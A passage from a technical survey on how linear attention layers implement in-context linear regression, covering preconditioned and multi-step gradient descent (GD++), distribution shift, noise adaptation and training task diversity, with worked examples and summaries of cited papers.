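Training runs that finish usually arrive at the same matrix, whose entries follow the variances of the training inputs. Calling such a step "adaptive" could mean two things. Training may fit the step size once to the statistics of many prompts and store it in the weights, or the model may compute the step size afresh from each prompt. Adagrad, a common optimiser, is adaptive in the second sense, because it divides each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of the sum of that coordinate's past squared gradients.

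The optimal single-layer matrix is adaptive only in the first sense. Its formula contains only statistics of the training distribution, which don't change with the prompt. In the prompt worked by hand earlier, the average of label times input was $b = (6, 2)$. A first Adagrad step from zero would move both coordinates equally, since it divides 6 by 6 and 2 by 2. The stored matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1/4, 1)$ multiplies the coordinates of $b$ by 1/4 and 1 regardless of their values.

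No choice of weights would make a single linear attention layer adapt its step to the prompt. The layer applies the same function to each example and the query, then averages the results, so its prediction for a whole prompt equals the average of its predictions for each example alone. In the worked prompt, these are 8.75, 2 and −0.25, which average to 3.5. Least squares lacks this property, since its smallest-norm solutions for the single examples predict 2, 2 and 0.2, which average to 1.4, while fitting all three examples together gives 3. Comparing a model's whole-prompt prediction with its single-example average requires no access to the weights, and the two would differ for any step size that depends on the prompt as a whole.

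### Predicting the error under a new input covariance

A frozen matrix also predicts how badly the layer will do on prompts unlike those in training. Suppose that the matrix is diagonal with entries $a_j$. The test prompts have $M$ noiseless examples, standard normal task vectors, and independent input coordinates with variances $\lambda'_j$ that add up to $t'$. The expected loss is then

$$\sum_j \lambda'_j\left[\left(1 - a_j\lambda'_j\right)^2 + \frac{a_j^2\,\lambda'_j\left(\lambda'_j + t'\right)}{M}\right].$$

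On a long prompt, the layer fits $a_j\lambda'_j$ times the true weight, so the first term measures how far the fitted weight is above or below the true one. The second term comes from random variation in a finite set of examples. Wu and colleagues' exact loss formula gives the same result and also covers non-diagonal matrices. A tester can insert the entries extracted from a trained layer without tuning anything.

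The table applies this to the running example, a layer with $A = \mathrm{diag}(0.90, 3.08)$ trained on 20-example prompts with covariance $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.25)$. The test prompts also have 20 examples.

| Test covariance | Frozen layer | Always predicting zero | Layer retrained on this covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 0.25), as in training | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| diag(0.25, 0.0625), inputs halved | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
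| identity | 5.87 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| diag(0.25, 1), variances swapped | 5.53 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| diag(4, 1), inputs doubled | 39.9 | 5.00 | 0.64 |

Least squares has zero loss in every row. With the variances swapped, the layer's estimate is about 22% of the first weight and three times the second. Overshooting increases the loss far more than falling short does, so a test that only shrinks the inputs could make the layer look robust.

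Swapping the variances also makes plain and preconditioned gradient descent much easier to tell apart than they are on the training distribution. The plain step's loss stays at 0.25, while the preconditioned step's loss rises from 0.16 to 5.53.

Changing the prompt length is a milder test. The stored matrix keeps the shrinkage that was right for 20 examples, so even on an infinitely long prompt it fits only 90% of the first weight and 77% of the second, and its loss stops falling at 0.024. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved in 2023 that this remaining loss is at most of order $1/n^2$ in the training length $n$, while the part that depends on the test length $M$ falls as $1/M$. When test prompts are shorter than the training prompts, the stored matrix regularises too little. For noisy labels and an $i$-th input variance that falls as $1/i^2$, results of Wu and colleagues imply that a layer tested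 on prompts 100 times shorter than its training prompts has roughly ten times the error of tuned ridge regression, up to constant factors.

### Shifts that a single layer tolerates

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett derived which other changes to the prompt do not harm the layer's predictions. With long training and test prompts, the layer approaches the best linear predictor for the prompt even when the labels come from a task vector of any length or direction, are noisy, or are not linear in the inputs. The query can also come from a different distribution than the examples, because the fitted weights do not depend on the query. Only a change in the distribution of the example inputs stops the stored inverse from cancelling the sample covariance.

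They point out that the transformers of Garg and colleagues also failed when the inputs were rescaled, although their predictions resembled those of least squares on ordinary prompts. Failure alone therefore doesn't show that a model uses a frozen preconditioner, since many other methods would fail too. The evidence comes from matching the size of the error in several rows of a table like the one above.

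Zhang, Frei and Bartlett drew a new diagonal covariance for every training prompt and proved that gradient flow still converges to a global minimum, from initializations like those in their fixed-covariance theorem. That minimum is still a single matrix, so training on many covariances does not make the step adapt to the prompt. For long prompts, the matrix's entry for a coordinate with random variance $\lambda$ is $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]/\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]$. If $\lambda$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, this entry is $2/6$, and the average prediction is a third of the correct answer.

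The layer gets a coordinate right only on prompts where that coordinate's variance is 3. The formula above gives an average loss of 1/3 per coordinate, compared with 1 for always predicting zero, and longer prompts cannot reduce it. Using the inverse of the average variance would give a loss of 3, because prompts with large variances dominate. A layer that computed its preconditioner from each prompt would have no error here.

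Full transformers adapt to new covariances better than a single linear layer does, so they compute more than one fixed step. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional inputs, with either an identity covariance or random exponential variances, and then multiplied the test covariance by 1, 4 or 9. The model trained only on the identity covariance handled random variances at scale 1 but failed at 4 and 9. Training on random variances helped, although the model still did not match least squares at scale 9. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) likewise reports that a full transformer handles new covariances better after training on variances drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. A single linear layer couldn't gain much from such training, because its best stored entry would be 2/3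 and on inputs with variance 4 it would fit 2.7 times the true weights.

### Noise levels that vary between prompts

A model with several linear attention layers can adapt to the prompt even though its weights are fixed, because later layers work on tokens that earlier layers have changed. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov et al., 2024) tested this with noisy labels. Each prompt had 20 examples with isotropic, ten-dimensional inputs and its own noise level, which the model was not told. When the noise level is known, the best method is ridge regression with a stronger penalty for noisier prompts.

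Much of their analysis concerns layers whose OV and KQ are diagonal, with one value for all input coordinates and one for the label. Four products of these values then describe a layer. With $S$, $b$ and $m$ (the sample covariance, the average of label times input, and the average squared label) recomputed from the current tokens, the update is

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j + \omega_{xx}\, S x_j + \omega_{xy}\, y_j\, b, \qquad y_j \leftarrow y_j + \omega_{yx}\, b^\top x_j + \omega_{yy}\, m\, y_j .$$

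The query token follows the same rule, with zero in its label slot at the start.

| Weight | Effect when negative |
|---|---|
| $\omega_{yx}$ | Takes a gradient step of size $-\omega_{yx}$ |
| $\omega_{xx}$ | Shrinks the inputs along directions in which this prompt varies most, which preconditions later steps |
| $\omega_{yy}$ | Shrinks the labels and the prediction, more strongly when the labels are large, as they tend to be on noisy prompts |
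| $\omega_{xy}$ | Makes the next gradient step smaller when least squares would leave large residuals |

The parameter $\omega_{xy}$ adds to each input a multiple of its label times $b$. Vladymyrov and colleagues show that if this change is small, the next gradient step keeps its usual direction but has its size multiplied by $1 + \omega_{xy}\rho$, where $\rho$ is the mean squared residual of least squares on the prompt. Noisy prompts have large residuals, so they get shorter steps, which resembles early stopping.

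A model with only $\omega_{yx}$ and $\omega_{xx}$ runs GD++, a form of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every layer and can converge as fast as a second-order method. GD++ adapts to the sample covariance of the prompt. For given inputs, however, its prediction is linear in the labels, so it cannot adapt to noise by shrinking the prediction when the labels look noisy. The other two weights break this linearity. Both involve the corner entry of KQ, which a single-layer test discards.

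Vladymyrov and colleagues trained single-head models with one to seven layers and kept the best of five seeds. The table shows the models' losses minus the loss of ridge regression that uses the true noise level, with the noise standard deviation drawn uniformly between 0 and 5.

| Layers | GD++ | Diagonal weights | Full matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.907 |
| 2 | 0.366 | 0.242 | 0.245 |
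| 3 | 0.344 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.059 | 0.065 |
| 7 | 0.344 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

With one layer there is no gain, as expected, because one layer can store only one step size. The one-layer loss without noise, 1.768, is about half the 3.55 given by the formula for the optimum, so the two agree if the reported losses include a factor of one half. GD++ stops improving at about the level of ridge regression with one penalty for all prompts (0.365). The diagonal model with four layers beats ridge regression with a noise level estimated from the residuals (0.068), and with seven layers it slightly beats a version of that method with two extra tuned parameters (0.049). Without noise, all three seven-layer models had a loss of about $10^{-12}$, so GD++ is weaker only when there is noise.

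This is good evidence that the trained models adjust to each prompt, but weaker evidence about how they do it. GD++ lacks both $\omega_{xy}$ and $\omega_{yy}$, so the comparison does not show which matters more. The models with full matrices learned mostly diagonal weights, possibly with some low-rank structure, so the four-number description probably captures much of what they do, but perhaps not everything.

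Adaptation can also be specific to the noise levels used in training. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that for two noise levels and very long prompts, two layers are enough to match the best ridge regression. The first layer takes a gradient step and the second rescales it. In their set-up the ideal scale is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, and the two layers can make the scale any straight-line function of $\sigma^2$. For $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$ the ideal scales are 0.5 and 0.1, and the line $0.55 - 0.05\sigma^2$ gives both. At $\sigma = 2$ it gives 0.35 instead of 0.2, and at $\sigma = 4$ it is negative, which reverses the sign of the prediction.

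Something similar may have happened in training. On prompts with noise levels 1 and 3, the seven-layer model with full matrices reached a loss of 0.010 and the diagonal one 0.018, but the diagonal model did better at noise levels that neither was trained on. A test for adaptation to noise should therefore include new levels. One simple version adds fresh noise to the labels of a fixed prompt many times and averages the fitted weights. As the noise grows, this average should stay the same for a frozen step or GD++, but shrink if the model adjusts to the noise.

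### Too few training prompts

All the formulas for the stored matrix assume unlimited training data. With $P$ prompts, training has $P$ equations for the $d^2$ entries of $U$. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports experiments with ten dimensions and 100 examples per prompt. A layer trained on ten prompts, which is far too few, fitted them almost perfectly while its test loss rose. Its weights started at zero, so it ended up worse than a layer that always predicts zero. With 100 prompts, the test loss fell throughout training.

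If $u$ is zero and there is no weight decay, the same analysis shows that the training loss is flat along $d^2 - P$ directions in weight space. Gradient descent never moves the weights along these directions, so a matrix extracted from such a run partly reflects its initialisation. In this case the model is memorising prompts, and no formula based on $\Sigma$ can predict the resulting matrix.

Merging keys and queries makes little difference here. In *Spin glass model of in-context learning*, Li, Bai and Huang (2025) trained merged and separate versions in 20 dimensions. With 120 prompts, neither found the right structure, although the separate version had the lower test error. With 720 prompts, both learned a similar diagonal matrix. They score a matrix by its cosine similarity $C$ to the identity. For the block $U$, the normalised distance used earlier equals $\sqrt{1 - C^2}$, so a similarity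 of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.44.

Near $P = d^2$, adding training prompts can increase the error. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the error for large $d$, partly by heuristic steps that their simulations support. For long prompts, fresh tasks, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, their formula gives an error of 0.52 with $0.5d^2$ prompts and 0.20 with $0.9d^2$. At $d^2$ the error is infinite, because the layer can only just fit every noisy label and doing so requires huge entries. With $2d^2$ prompts the error falls to 0.02. This rise and second fall, known as double descent, also appeared in their trained softmax transformers, where the number of prompts at the peak grew roughly as $d^2$. Weight decay flattens the peak, and the authors doubt that the peak occurs when every training step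 uses fresh prompts.

Wu and colleagues found in 2023 that training on fresh prompts can need far fewer than $d^2$ of them. Their bound on the excess loss is about $d^2/P$ for isotropic inputs, ignoring logarithms, but much smaller when a few input directions account for most of the variance. Fewer prompts are enough in that case because entries in low-variance directions hardly affect the loss, and training may leave them close to their starting values.

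### Too few training tasks

In the experiments on small $P$, every prompt had its own task vector, so few prompts also meant few tasks. Lu and colleagues varied the two numbers independently by drawing a fixed pool of $k$ task vectors and sampling any number of prompts from it. They compared the error on new tasks with the error on tasks from the pool.

The earlier formula for task vectors with covariance $\Omega$ still applies, with the average of $w w^\top$ over the pool as $\Omega$. For isotropic inputs, the entry of $U$ along an eigenvector of this average with eigenvalue $\omega$ is

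$$\frac{\omega}{\left(1 + \frac1n\right)\omega + \frac{\tau}{n}},$$

where $\tau$ is again the total variance of a label. On long prompts this is close to 1 in directions that the pool uses, and it is exactly 0 in all others. A pool with $k < d$ vectors leaves $d - k$ directions unused, so the layer misses a fraction $1 - k/d$ of a typical new task vector. Lu and colleagues obtain the same value for the gap between new and old tasks, in the limit of long prompts, plentiful data and noiseless labels. The gap vanishes at $k = d$.

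Below $k = d$, the regime that Lu and colleagues describe as memorisation, a single linear layer stores the subspace that its training tasks span, not the tasks themselves. A true memoriser would compare the prompt with each stored task vector and average those that fit best. Lu and colleagues show that such a method needs a pool exponentially large in $d$ to do well on new tasks, whereas the linear layer's gap falls as $d/k$ once the pool is large. In a softmax transformer with two blocks, the gap also dropped towards zero, at a pool size somewhat below $d$.

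With noisy labels, the unused entries may not be zero in practice. Long prompts from a small pool contain almost no information about the unused directions, so an unregularised fit can give those entries large, arbitrary values. According to the formulas of Lu and colleagues, the error on new tasks then grows without limit as prompts get longer, if the ratio of training prompts to $d^2$ stays fixed.

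*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) tests the subspace picture with task vectors drawn from several low-dimensional subspaces that share some directions. The trained layer solves any task in their combined span, including tasks that mix subspaces in ways that never occur in training, but fails on tasks outside it. This follows from the formula for $U$, which depends on the tasks only through the average of $w w^\top$, so gaps between the subspaces do not affect it. For long noiseless prompts, a task vector of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ to the span should have a loss of $\sin^2\theta$, or 0.25 at 30 degrees.

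Shared directions also speed up training. The layer learns them first, because they occur in every subspace, and then quickly learns the rest. The plateau is shorter than for a single task distribution with the same span, and the paper finds the same effect in GPT-2. Weights read after the layer has learned the shared directions but before it learns the rest would show only the shared ones.

These studies of small task pools and subspaces all use isotropic inputs, so they support the claim that the step matches the task vectors but do not test whether it also matches the input covariance. For a model trained on a small pool, the target for $U$ should be computed from the pool's own average of $w w^\top$. A layer that matches this target has learned the correct preconditioner for a narrow set of tasks, even if it does badly on new tasks. A layer has memorised its training prompts if it fits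 them well but has a large error on fresh prompts built from the same task vectors.

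## Reading the weights of several stacked layers

A single linear attention layer takes one preconditioned gradient step. If a model has several layers with separate weights, and those weights follow a particular pattern of zeros, each layer takes one step and there is one matrix to extract from each. Trained models may not follow this pattern, because some entries that have no effect in a single layer do affect the output of a deeper model.

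### One preconditioner per layer

In 2023, Ahn and colleagues analysed models in which layer $\ell$ has the weights

$$W_{OV}^{(\ell)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{KQ}^{(\ell)} = \begin{pmatrix} -A_\ell & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The upper rows of OV are zero, so the inputs never change. Each layer updates only the label slots, and it does this for every token, not just the query:

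$$y_j^{(\ell+1)} = y_j^{(\ell)} - \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n y_i^{(\ell)}\, x_i^\top A_\ell\, x_j .$$

Their Lemma 1 establishes that $L$ such layers perform $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent from zero. The proof is by induction. Suppose that after $\ell$ layers each example's label slot holds the residual $y_i - w_\ell^\top x_i$, and the query's slot holds $-w_\ell^\top x_q$. With $w_0 = 0$ this is true at the start. The average of residual times input is $b - S w_\ell$, which is the negative gradient $-\nabla L(w_\ell)$. The next layer therefore subtracts $(b - S w_\ell)^\top A_\ell\, x_j$ from the slot of every token. For symmetric $A_\ell$, the slots keep the same form, with the new weights

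$$w_{\ell+1} = w_\ell - A_\ell \nabla L(w_\ell).$$

Flipping the sign of the query's slot after the last layer gives the prediction $w_L^\top x_q$.

The prompt worked by hand earlier had the task vector $(1, 2)$ and the inputs $(3, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. One step with $A = \mathrm{diag}(1/4, 1)$ gave the weights $(1.5, 2)$, so after the first layer the label slots hold the residuals $-1.5$, 0 and 1.5. The average of residual times input is now $(-3, 0)$, so a second layer with the same matrix moves the weights to $(0.75, 2)$. The prediction for the query $(1, 1)$ changes from 3.5 to 2.75, and the correct answer is 3. If the second layer had 1/6 in place of 1/4, the prediction would be exactly 3.

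With noiseless labels, the error after $L$ layers is a product:

$$w^* - w_L = (I - A_{L-1}S)\cdots(I - A_1 S)(I - A_0 S)\, w^* .$$

In 2024, Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that after any layer of a linear attention model, whatever the model's weights, the query's label slot is a linear function of the query input. A hidden weight vector therefore always exists, so finding one is not by itself evidence of gradient descent. Lemma 1 is a stronger claim because it specifies how that vector changes from one layer to the next.

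The lemma's zeros matter more here than in a single layer. The upper rows of OV change the inputs that later layers use, so they affect the prediction in every layer but the last. The last column of KQ matters in every layer because it multiplies the label slot of the token being updated. That slot is generally nonzero for the examples, and for the query it is zero only before the first layer.

### Critical points and minima

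For one layer, Ahn and colleagues found a global minimum without assuming any zeros. For deeper models they have three weaker results.

| Theorem | Layers | Assumed weights | Inputs and task vectors | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | two | zero pattern above, symmetric $A_\ell$ | both standard normal | some global minimum has diagonal $A_0$ and $A_1$ |
| 3 | any number | zero pattern above | normal, with covariances $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma^{-1}$ | the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero with every $A_\ell$ a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$ |
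| 4 | any number | same, plus a free block $B_\ell$ in the upper left of OV | same as Theorem 3 | same, with every $B_\ell$ a multiple of the identity |

Only Theorem 2 concerns a global minimum. Rotating both matrices together leaves the loss unchanged because the data distribution is the same in every direction, so a trained pair could be far from diagonal and still be optimal. The proof implies that the two matrices share their eigenvectors, which a tester can check by comparing their products in both orders. The theorem does not establish that either matrix is a multiple of the identity. It allows, for example, a model whose first step is long along one axis and short along another.

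The proof of Theorem 3 uses the symmetry of the whitened inputs. Suppose every $A_\ell$ equals $a_\ell \Sigma^{-1}$ for some number $a_\ell$. Ahn and colleagues show that a small change to one of these matrices, in any direction, has the same first-order effect on the loss as some change to its coefficient $a_\ell$. So if no small change to the $L$ coefficients alters the loss to first order, no small change to the full matrices does either.

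In Theorem 3, the loss grows without limit as any multiple grows, so some finite choice of multiples gives the lowest loss within this family, and the gradient is zero there. This rules out the possibility, which the paper notes, that the gradient might approach zero without reaching it.

The theorem does not give the multiples, but they follow from a short calculation. Let $\tilde S = \Sigma^{-1/2} S\, \Sigma^{-1/2}$ be the sample covariance of the whitened inputs. For two layers, the loss is the average of

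$$\mathrm{tr}\left[(I - a_0 \tilde S)^2 (I - a_1 \tilde S)^2\right],$$

which does not depend on $\Sigma$. For $d = 5$ and $n = 20$, the known moments of normally distributed data give the following values. Always predicting zero has a loss of 5, and the best single step has a loss of 1.15.

| $a_0$ and $a_1$ | Loss | Type of point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 and 0.52 | 0.36 | lowest loss for multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$ |
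| 0.52 and 1.25 | 0.36 | equally low |
| 0.74 and 0.74 | 0.50 | critical point, but a saddle |
| 0.88 and 0.88 | 0.68 | average of the first two, not critical |

The third row gives a critical point that is not a minimum. The gradient is zero there, and the model takes two proper preconditioned steps, but making one step longer and the other shorter reduces the loss. Theorem 3 would be true even if all of its critical points were saddles like this one. The theorem also does not settle whether matrices that are not multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$ would do better than 0.36.

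The first two rows are an instance of Lemma 4 in the same paper. When every $A_\ell$ is a multiple of the same matrix, the factors in the error formula commute, so swapping two layers leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore has several critical points. With three layers, $d = 5$ and $n = 20$, the best multiples, or step sizes, are 0.42, 0.69 and 1.71, which give a loss of 0.13 in any of their six orders. Comparing trained step sizes with the prediction therefore requires sorting them first. Averaging layer 1 over several runs would mix short and long steps and suggest a step size that no run had used.

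### Three trained layers

Ahn and colleagues tested Theorem 3 by training three layers with $d = 5$ and $n = 20$. The input covariance had eigenvalues 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 1, and they rotated it at random for each of five runs. They drew the initial entries of $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$ from a normal distribution. They trained with Adam on batches of 20,000 prompts, replacing the batch every 100 steps.

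They tracked the normalised distance from each matrix to a multiple of the identity, before and after whitening. The whitened matrices approached the identity, as the theorem suggests, while the distance for the raw matrices stayed constant. Moving from a random matrix to $\Sigma^{-1}$ would have lowered the raw distance only from about 0.98 to 0.78, whereas plain gradient steps would have brought it to zero.

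The loss fell almost to zero, which Ahn and colleagues take as a sign that training had reached a global minimum. In the calculation above, the best three steps of this form leave a loss of 0.13 out of 5, so a final loss clearly below that would mean that training had reached a better solution than multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The distance measure ignores scale, so the experiment did not test the three step sizes.

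Preconditioning helps most in the direction with eigenvalue 0.0625, where the inputs vary least. In a prompt whose sample variances are all 20% below their expected values, the variances are 0.8 in the three fast directions, 0.2 in the next and 0.05 in the slowest. A plain step of size 1 removes 5% of the remaining error in the slowest direction, so $0.95^3$, or 86%, remains after three steps. A step with the matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ removes 80% of the remaining error in every direction, so 0.8% remains after three steps. Plain descent would need about 94 steps to reduce the error in the slowest direction that much.

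Longer plain steps might look like a way out. Steps of size 1, 4 and 16 would remove the error completely if the sample variances matched $\Sigma$ exactly, because each step would finish the directions with one of the three variances. On the prompt with lower variances, however, these steps multiply the error in the fast directions by

$$(1 - 0.8)(1 - 3.2)(1 - 12.8) \approx 5.2 .$$

The slowest direction would improve, but the overall prediction would be much worse than predicting zero. Comparisons of plain and preconditioned descent should therefore use prompts of realistic length, because infinitely long ones can make plain descent look better than it is.

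Five further runs tested Theorem 4, with $n = 10$ and the blocks $B_0$ and $B_1$ also trained. ($B_2$ has no effect, because no later layer uses the inputs it changes.) Both blocks approached multiples of the identity, the matrices $A_\ell$ again approached multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$, and the loss appeared to approach zero. The optimiser is given as Adam in the description of the set-up but as L-BFGS, which uses curvature as well as gradients, in the description of the loss curve, so anyone repeating the experiment may want to try both.

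In both experiments, Ahn and colleagues fixed the remaining entries at zero and the corner of OV at 1. The runs are good evidence that the free blocks take their predicted form when the other entries already have theirs, but they do not test whether training would produce the zeros.

### How GD++ improves the conditioning

The block $B_\ell$ in Theorem 4 changes the inputs between gradient steps. For isotropic data the resulting algorithm is GD++, which von Oswald and colleagues had identified in 2023 as a description of trained models. Each layer updates the labels as before, and also replaces every input by

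$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\, x_j ,$$

where $S$ is the sample covariance of the current inputs and $\gamma$ is a number stored in the weights. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions in which they vary most. The new sample covariance is $(I - \gamma S)\, S\, (I - \gamma S)$, so each eigenvalue $s$ becomes

$$s\,(1 - \gamma s)^2 .$$

Suppose that the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the smallest is 0.0625, so the condition number, their ratio, is 16. With $\gamma = 1/3$, the largest becomes 0.444 while the smallest only falls to 0.060, and the condition number drops to 7.4. If every layer sets $\gamma$ to a third of the reciprocal of its largest eigenvalue, the condition number changes as follows:

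| Layers of input changes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number | 16 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.26 | 1.04 | 1.001 |

After six such layers, all directions have almost the same variance, and one gradient step in a seventh layer reduces the error to less than 0.1%. To reach the same error, plain gradient descent would need about 55 steps with the best constant step size, or about 15 with the best sequence of varying step sizes.

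The change also explains why later steps can be larger. A gradient step reduces the error in every direction only if its size is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. In the example, that limit rises from 2 to 4.5 after one layer. After six layers the largest eigenvalue is only 0.008, and the best step size is about 130. In the runs that trained $B_0$ and $B_1$, Ahn and colleagues found that the size of $A_\ell$ increased from layer to layer, with a tiny first step and a large last one. The trend was weaker in the runs without these blocks, as expected, because the order of the steps does not affect the loss when the inputs don't change.

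Vladymyrov and colleagues proved the general result. While the condition number $\kappa$ is above 1.1, each layer reduces it by at least a constant factor. Below that, if $\kappa = 1 + \epsilon$, the next layer brings it to at most $1 + 2\epsilon^2$, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each layer. To reach a relative accuracy $\epsilon$, GD++ needs a number of layers of order

$$\log \kappa + \log\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} .$$

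Usually only second-order methods such as Newton's method converge this fast. GD++ does it without inverting a matrix.

The proof chooses each $\gamma$ to suit the eigenvalues, but a trained model must use the same values for every prompt. If $\gamma$ is too large for some prompt, an eigenvalue close to $1/\gamma$ shrinks to almost nothing, and later layers can hardly learn in that direction. Von Oswald and colleagues studied this trade-off in a two-layer model with shared weights, trained on prompts with 25 examples in ten dimensions. The model learned $\gamma = 0.099$, where the layer sums over the examples without dividing by $n$. Across 10,000 prompts, the eigenvalues of that sum ranged from 0.097 to 7.7, below $1/\gamma = 10.1$. One layer compresses this range to between 0.095 and 1.5, reducing the ratio of its largest to smallest value from 80 to 16. The researchers found that the condition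 numbers rise rapidly for $\gamma$ above 0.1, which is just above the value the model learned.

GD++ is more flexible than plain descent even though it has few parameters. For isotropic inputs, the error in each direction is a polynomial in the prompt's eigenvalue $s$. After $L$ steps of plain descent, this polynomial has degree $L$. Each GD++ layer also transforms the eigenvalue, tripling its degree as a polynomial in $s$, so the error has degree 4 after two layers, 13 after three and 121 after five. The higher degree lets a few layers fit a wide range of eigenvalues.

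### A five-layer model with separate weights

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a five-layer linear attention model with different weights in each layer, on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions. They did not force any weights to be zero, but the weights started very close to zero. The model's loss was clearly lower than that of five plain gradient descent steps with tuned step sizes. GD++ matched the model almost perfectly once they had tuned a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer. That makes ten parameters, but only nine matter because the last $\gamma$ has no effect on the prediction. Early in training, the model resembled plain gradient descent about as closely as it resembled GD++, but later it resembled GD++ more closely.

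Von Oswald and colleagues compared the five-layer model with GD++ through its outputs, using losses, predictions and sensitivities. The weight plots in their paper cover only a single layer and a three-layer model with shared weights. Because they tuned GD++ to fit, the match shows that some member of a flexible family of algorithms behaves like the model, but not that each layer performs the corresponding step. A twelve-layer model with four attention heads and additional feed-forward layers also behaved much like GD++, though they only hypothesise that this model approximates it.

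The match worsened on inputs far outside the training range. For models with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues clipped every token to values between $-10$ and 10 after each layer, in the trained model and the control. Clipping limits how far the loss can rise, so it alone may make the two losses level off together on very large inputs, regardless of the algorithm.

Interpolation worked for a single layer but failed for most seeds with several stacked layers. Averaging the trained weights with those of GD++ increased the loss, even after von Oswald and colleagues rescaled KQ and OV within each layer. They attribute this to scale factors that influence each other across layers, and leave a better correction to future work.

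Such an ambiguity can arise, for example, on long prompts with isotropic inputs of variance 1. There $S$ is close to the identity, so an input change with $\gamma = 0.3$ multiplies every input by 0.7. This shrinks both the next layer's scores and the inputs that enter its average, so its step has to be $1/0.7^2$, or 2.04, times as large to have the same effect. A model with $\gamma = 0$ and a next step of 1 therefore gives the same predictions as one with $\gamma = 0.3$ and a next step of 2.04. Averaging the two gives $\gamma = 0.15$ and a step of 1.52, which is effectively about 10% too long. Rescaling within each layer cannot correct this, because the two models distribute the same computation differently between layers.

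On shorter prompts the two models are no longer exactly equivalent, because $S$ varies from prompt to prompt. But their losses may still be close, in which case training would only weakly favor one over the other. A failed interpolation is therefore weak evidence against GD++. A better test would be to multiply out the input changes and gradient steps of all layers and compare the resulting polynomial in $s$ with that of GD++. For isotropic data this polynomial determines the predictions, regardless of how the changes and steps are distributed across layers.

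### Training without the imposed zeros

The zero pattern is not optimal for shallow models. Vladymyrov and colleagues compared unrestricted matrices with GD++, which tests this directly when the labels have no noise. The table adds the loss of the best plain gradient descent steps, calculated from the moments of the data with the same factor of one half.

| Layers | Best plain steps | GD++ | Full matrices |
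|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.768 | 1.768 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.341 | 0.264 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.019 | 0.012 |

Most of the improvement over plain descent comes from the input changes. But with two layers, the full model's loss is 23% below that of GD++. A model with diagonal matrices has almost the same loss as the full one, 0.265, so the extra improvement does not depend on off-diagonal entries. It must come from the corner entry of KQ, which GD++ lacks and Theorem 4 sets to zero. So for two layers and isotropic data, the critical points in that theorem are very probably not global minima of the unrestricted problem.

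The paper does not explain why the corner entry helps when there is no noise to adapt to. One plausible reason is that the entry lets the model adjust its steps to the current prompt's residuals, as the classical conjugate gradient method does, whereas GD++'s steps depend only on the inputs. The advantage disappears with depth, and with four layers the loss is about 0.0001 for GD++ and 0.00016 for the full model. A difference this small may reflect how well each run converged. Both losses are the best of five seeds, so a typical run may do worse.

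Proofs for deep models still depend on imposed structure. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a related case, a linear attention model that estimates the value of states by temporal difference learning, which updates each state's estimate using the next state's estimate. The paper shows that weights implementing this method are among the global minimisers of a training loss. But it fixes a pattern of zeros in the weights in advance and makes all layers share the same weights, and the result holds in the limit of infinitely many layers.

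Two papers from 2026 describe small trained models that seem to have learned something other than gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) trains a small stack of linear attention layers with layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard size. For one input variable, the least-squares slope is a covariance divided by a variance. The paper constructs weights that use layer normalisation to do this division, and compares them with the trained weights.

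The training used $\ell_1$ regularisation, which penalises the absolute values of the weights and pushes unnecessary ones to zero. This makes the pattern readable while constraining the weights less than fixing zeros in advance. The penalty could favour one algorithm over another, but the paper reports similar results without it. The trained model matches the construction only partly, since their outputs differ somewhat and one of the runs may not have used layer normalisation for the division.

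*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), a follow-up with masked attention, attributes the closed-form solution to the small size of the model. A model with few layers can take only a few gradient steps, so a direct formula may work better. Gradient descent may become effective in larger models. Both papers call the evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear", which is fair for deeper models with separate weights but too pessimistic for a single linear layer, where researchers have compared the matrices directly.

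Normalisation also does not always help. With ten input variables, von Oswald and colleagues found that adding it to one- and two-layer linear attention models made them perform worse than one or two steps of gradient descent. They suggest that it removes information about the size of the inputs and labels. Least squares needs only a single division with one input variable, but a matrix inverse with ten.

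### Multi-step descent through a chain of thought

A model can also take several gradient steps by outputting intermediate results instead of passing them through more layers. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) analyses a single linear attention layer that has to output the task vector itself. The model adds each new weight vector to the prompt as a token and runs the layer again. This imitates chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

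Each example token has the form $(x_i, y_i, 0, 0)$, and each weight token the form $(0, 0, w, 1)$. The layer uses the latest weight token as its query. In the construction, KQ gives example $i$ the score

$$x_i^\top w - y_i ,$$

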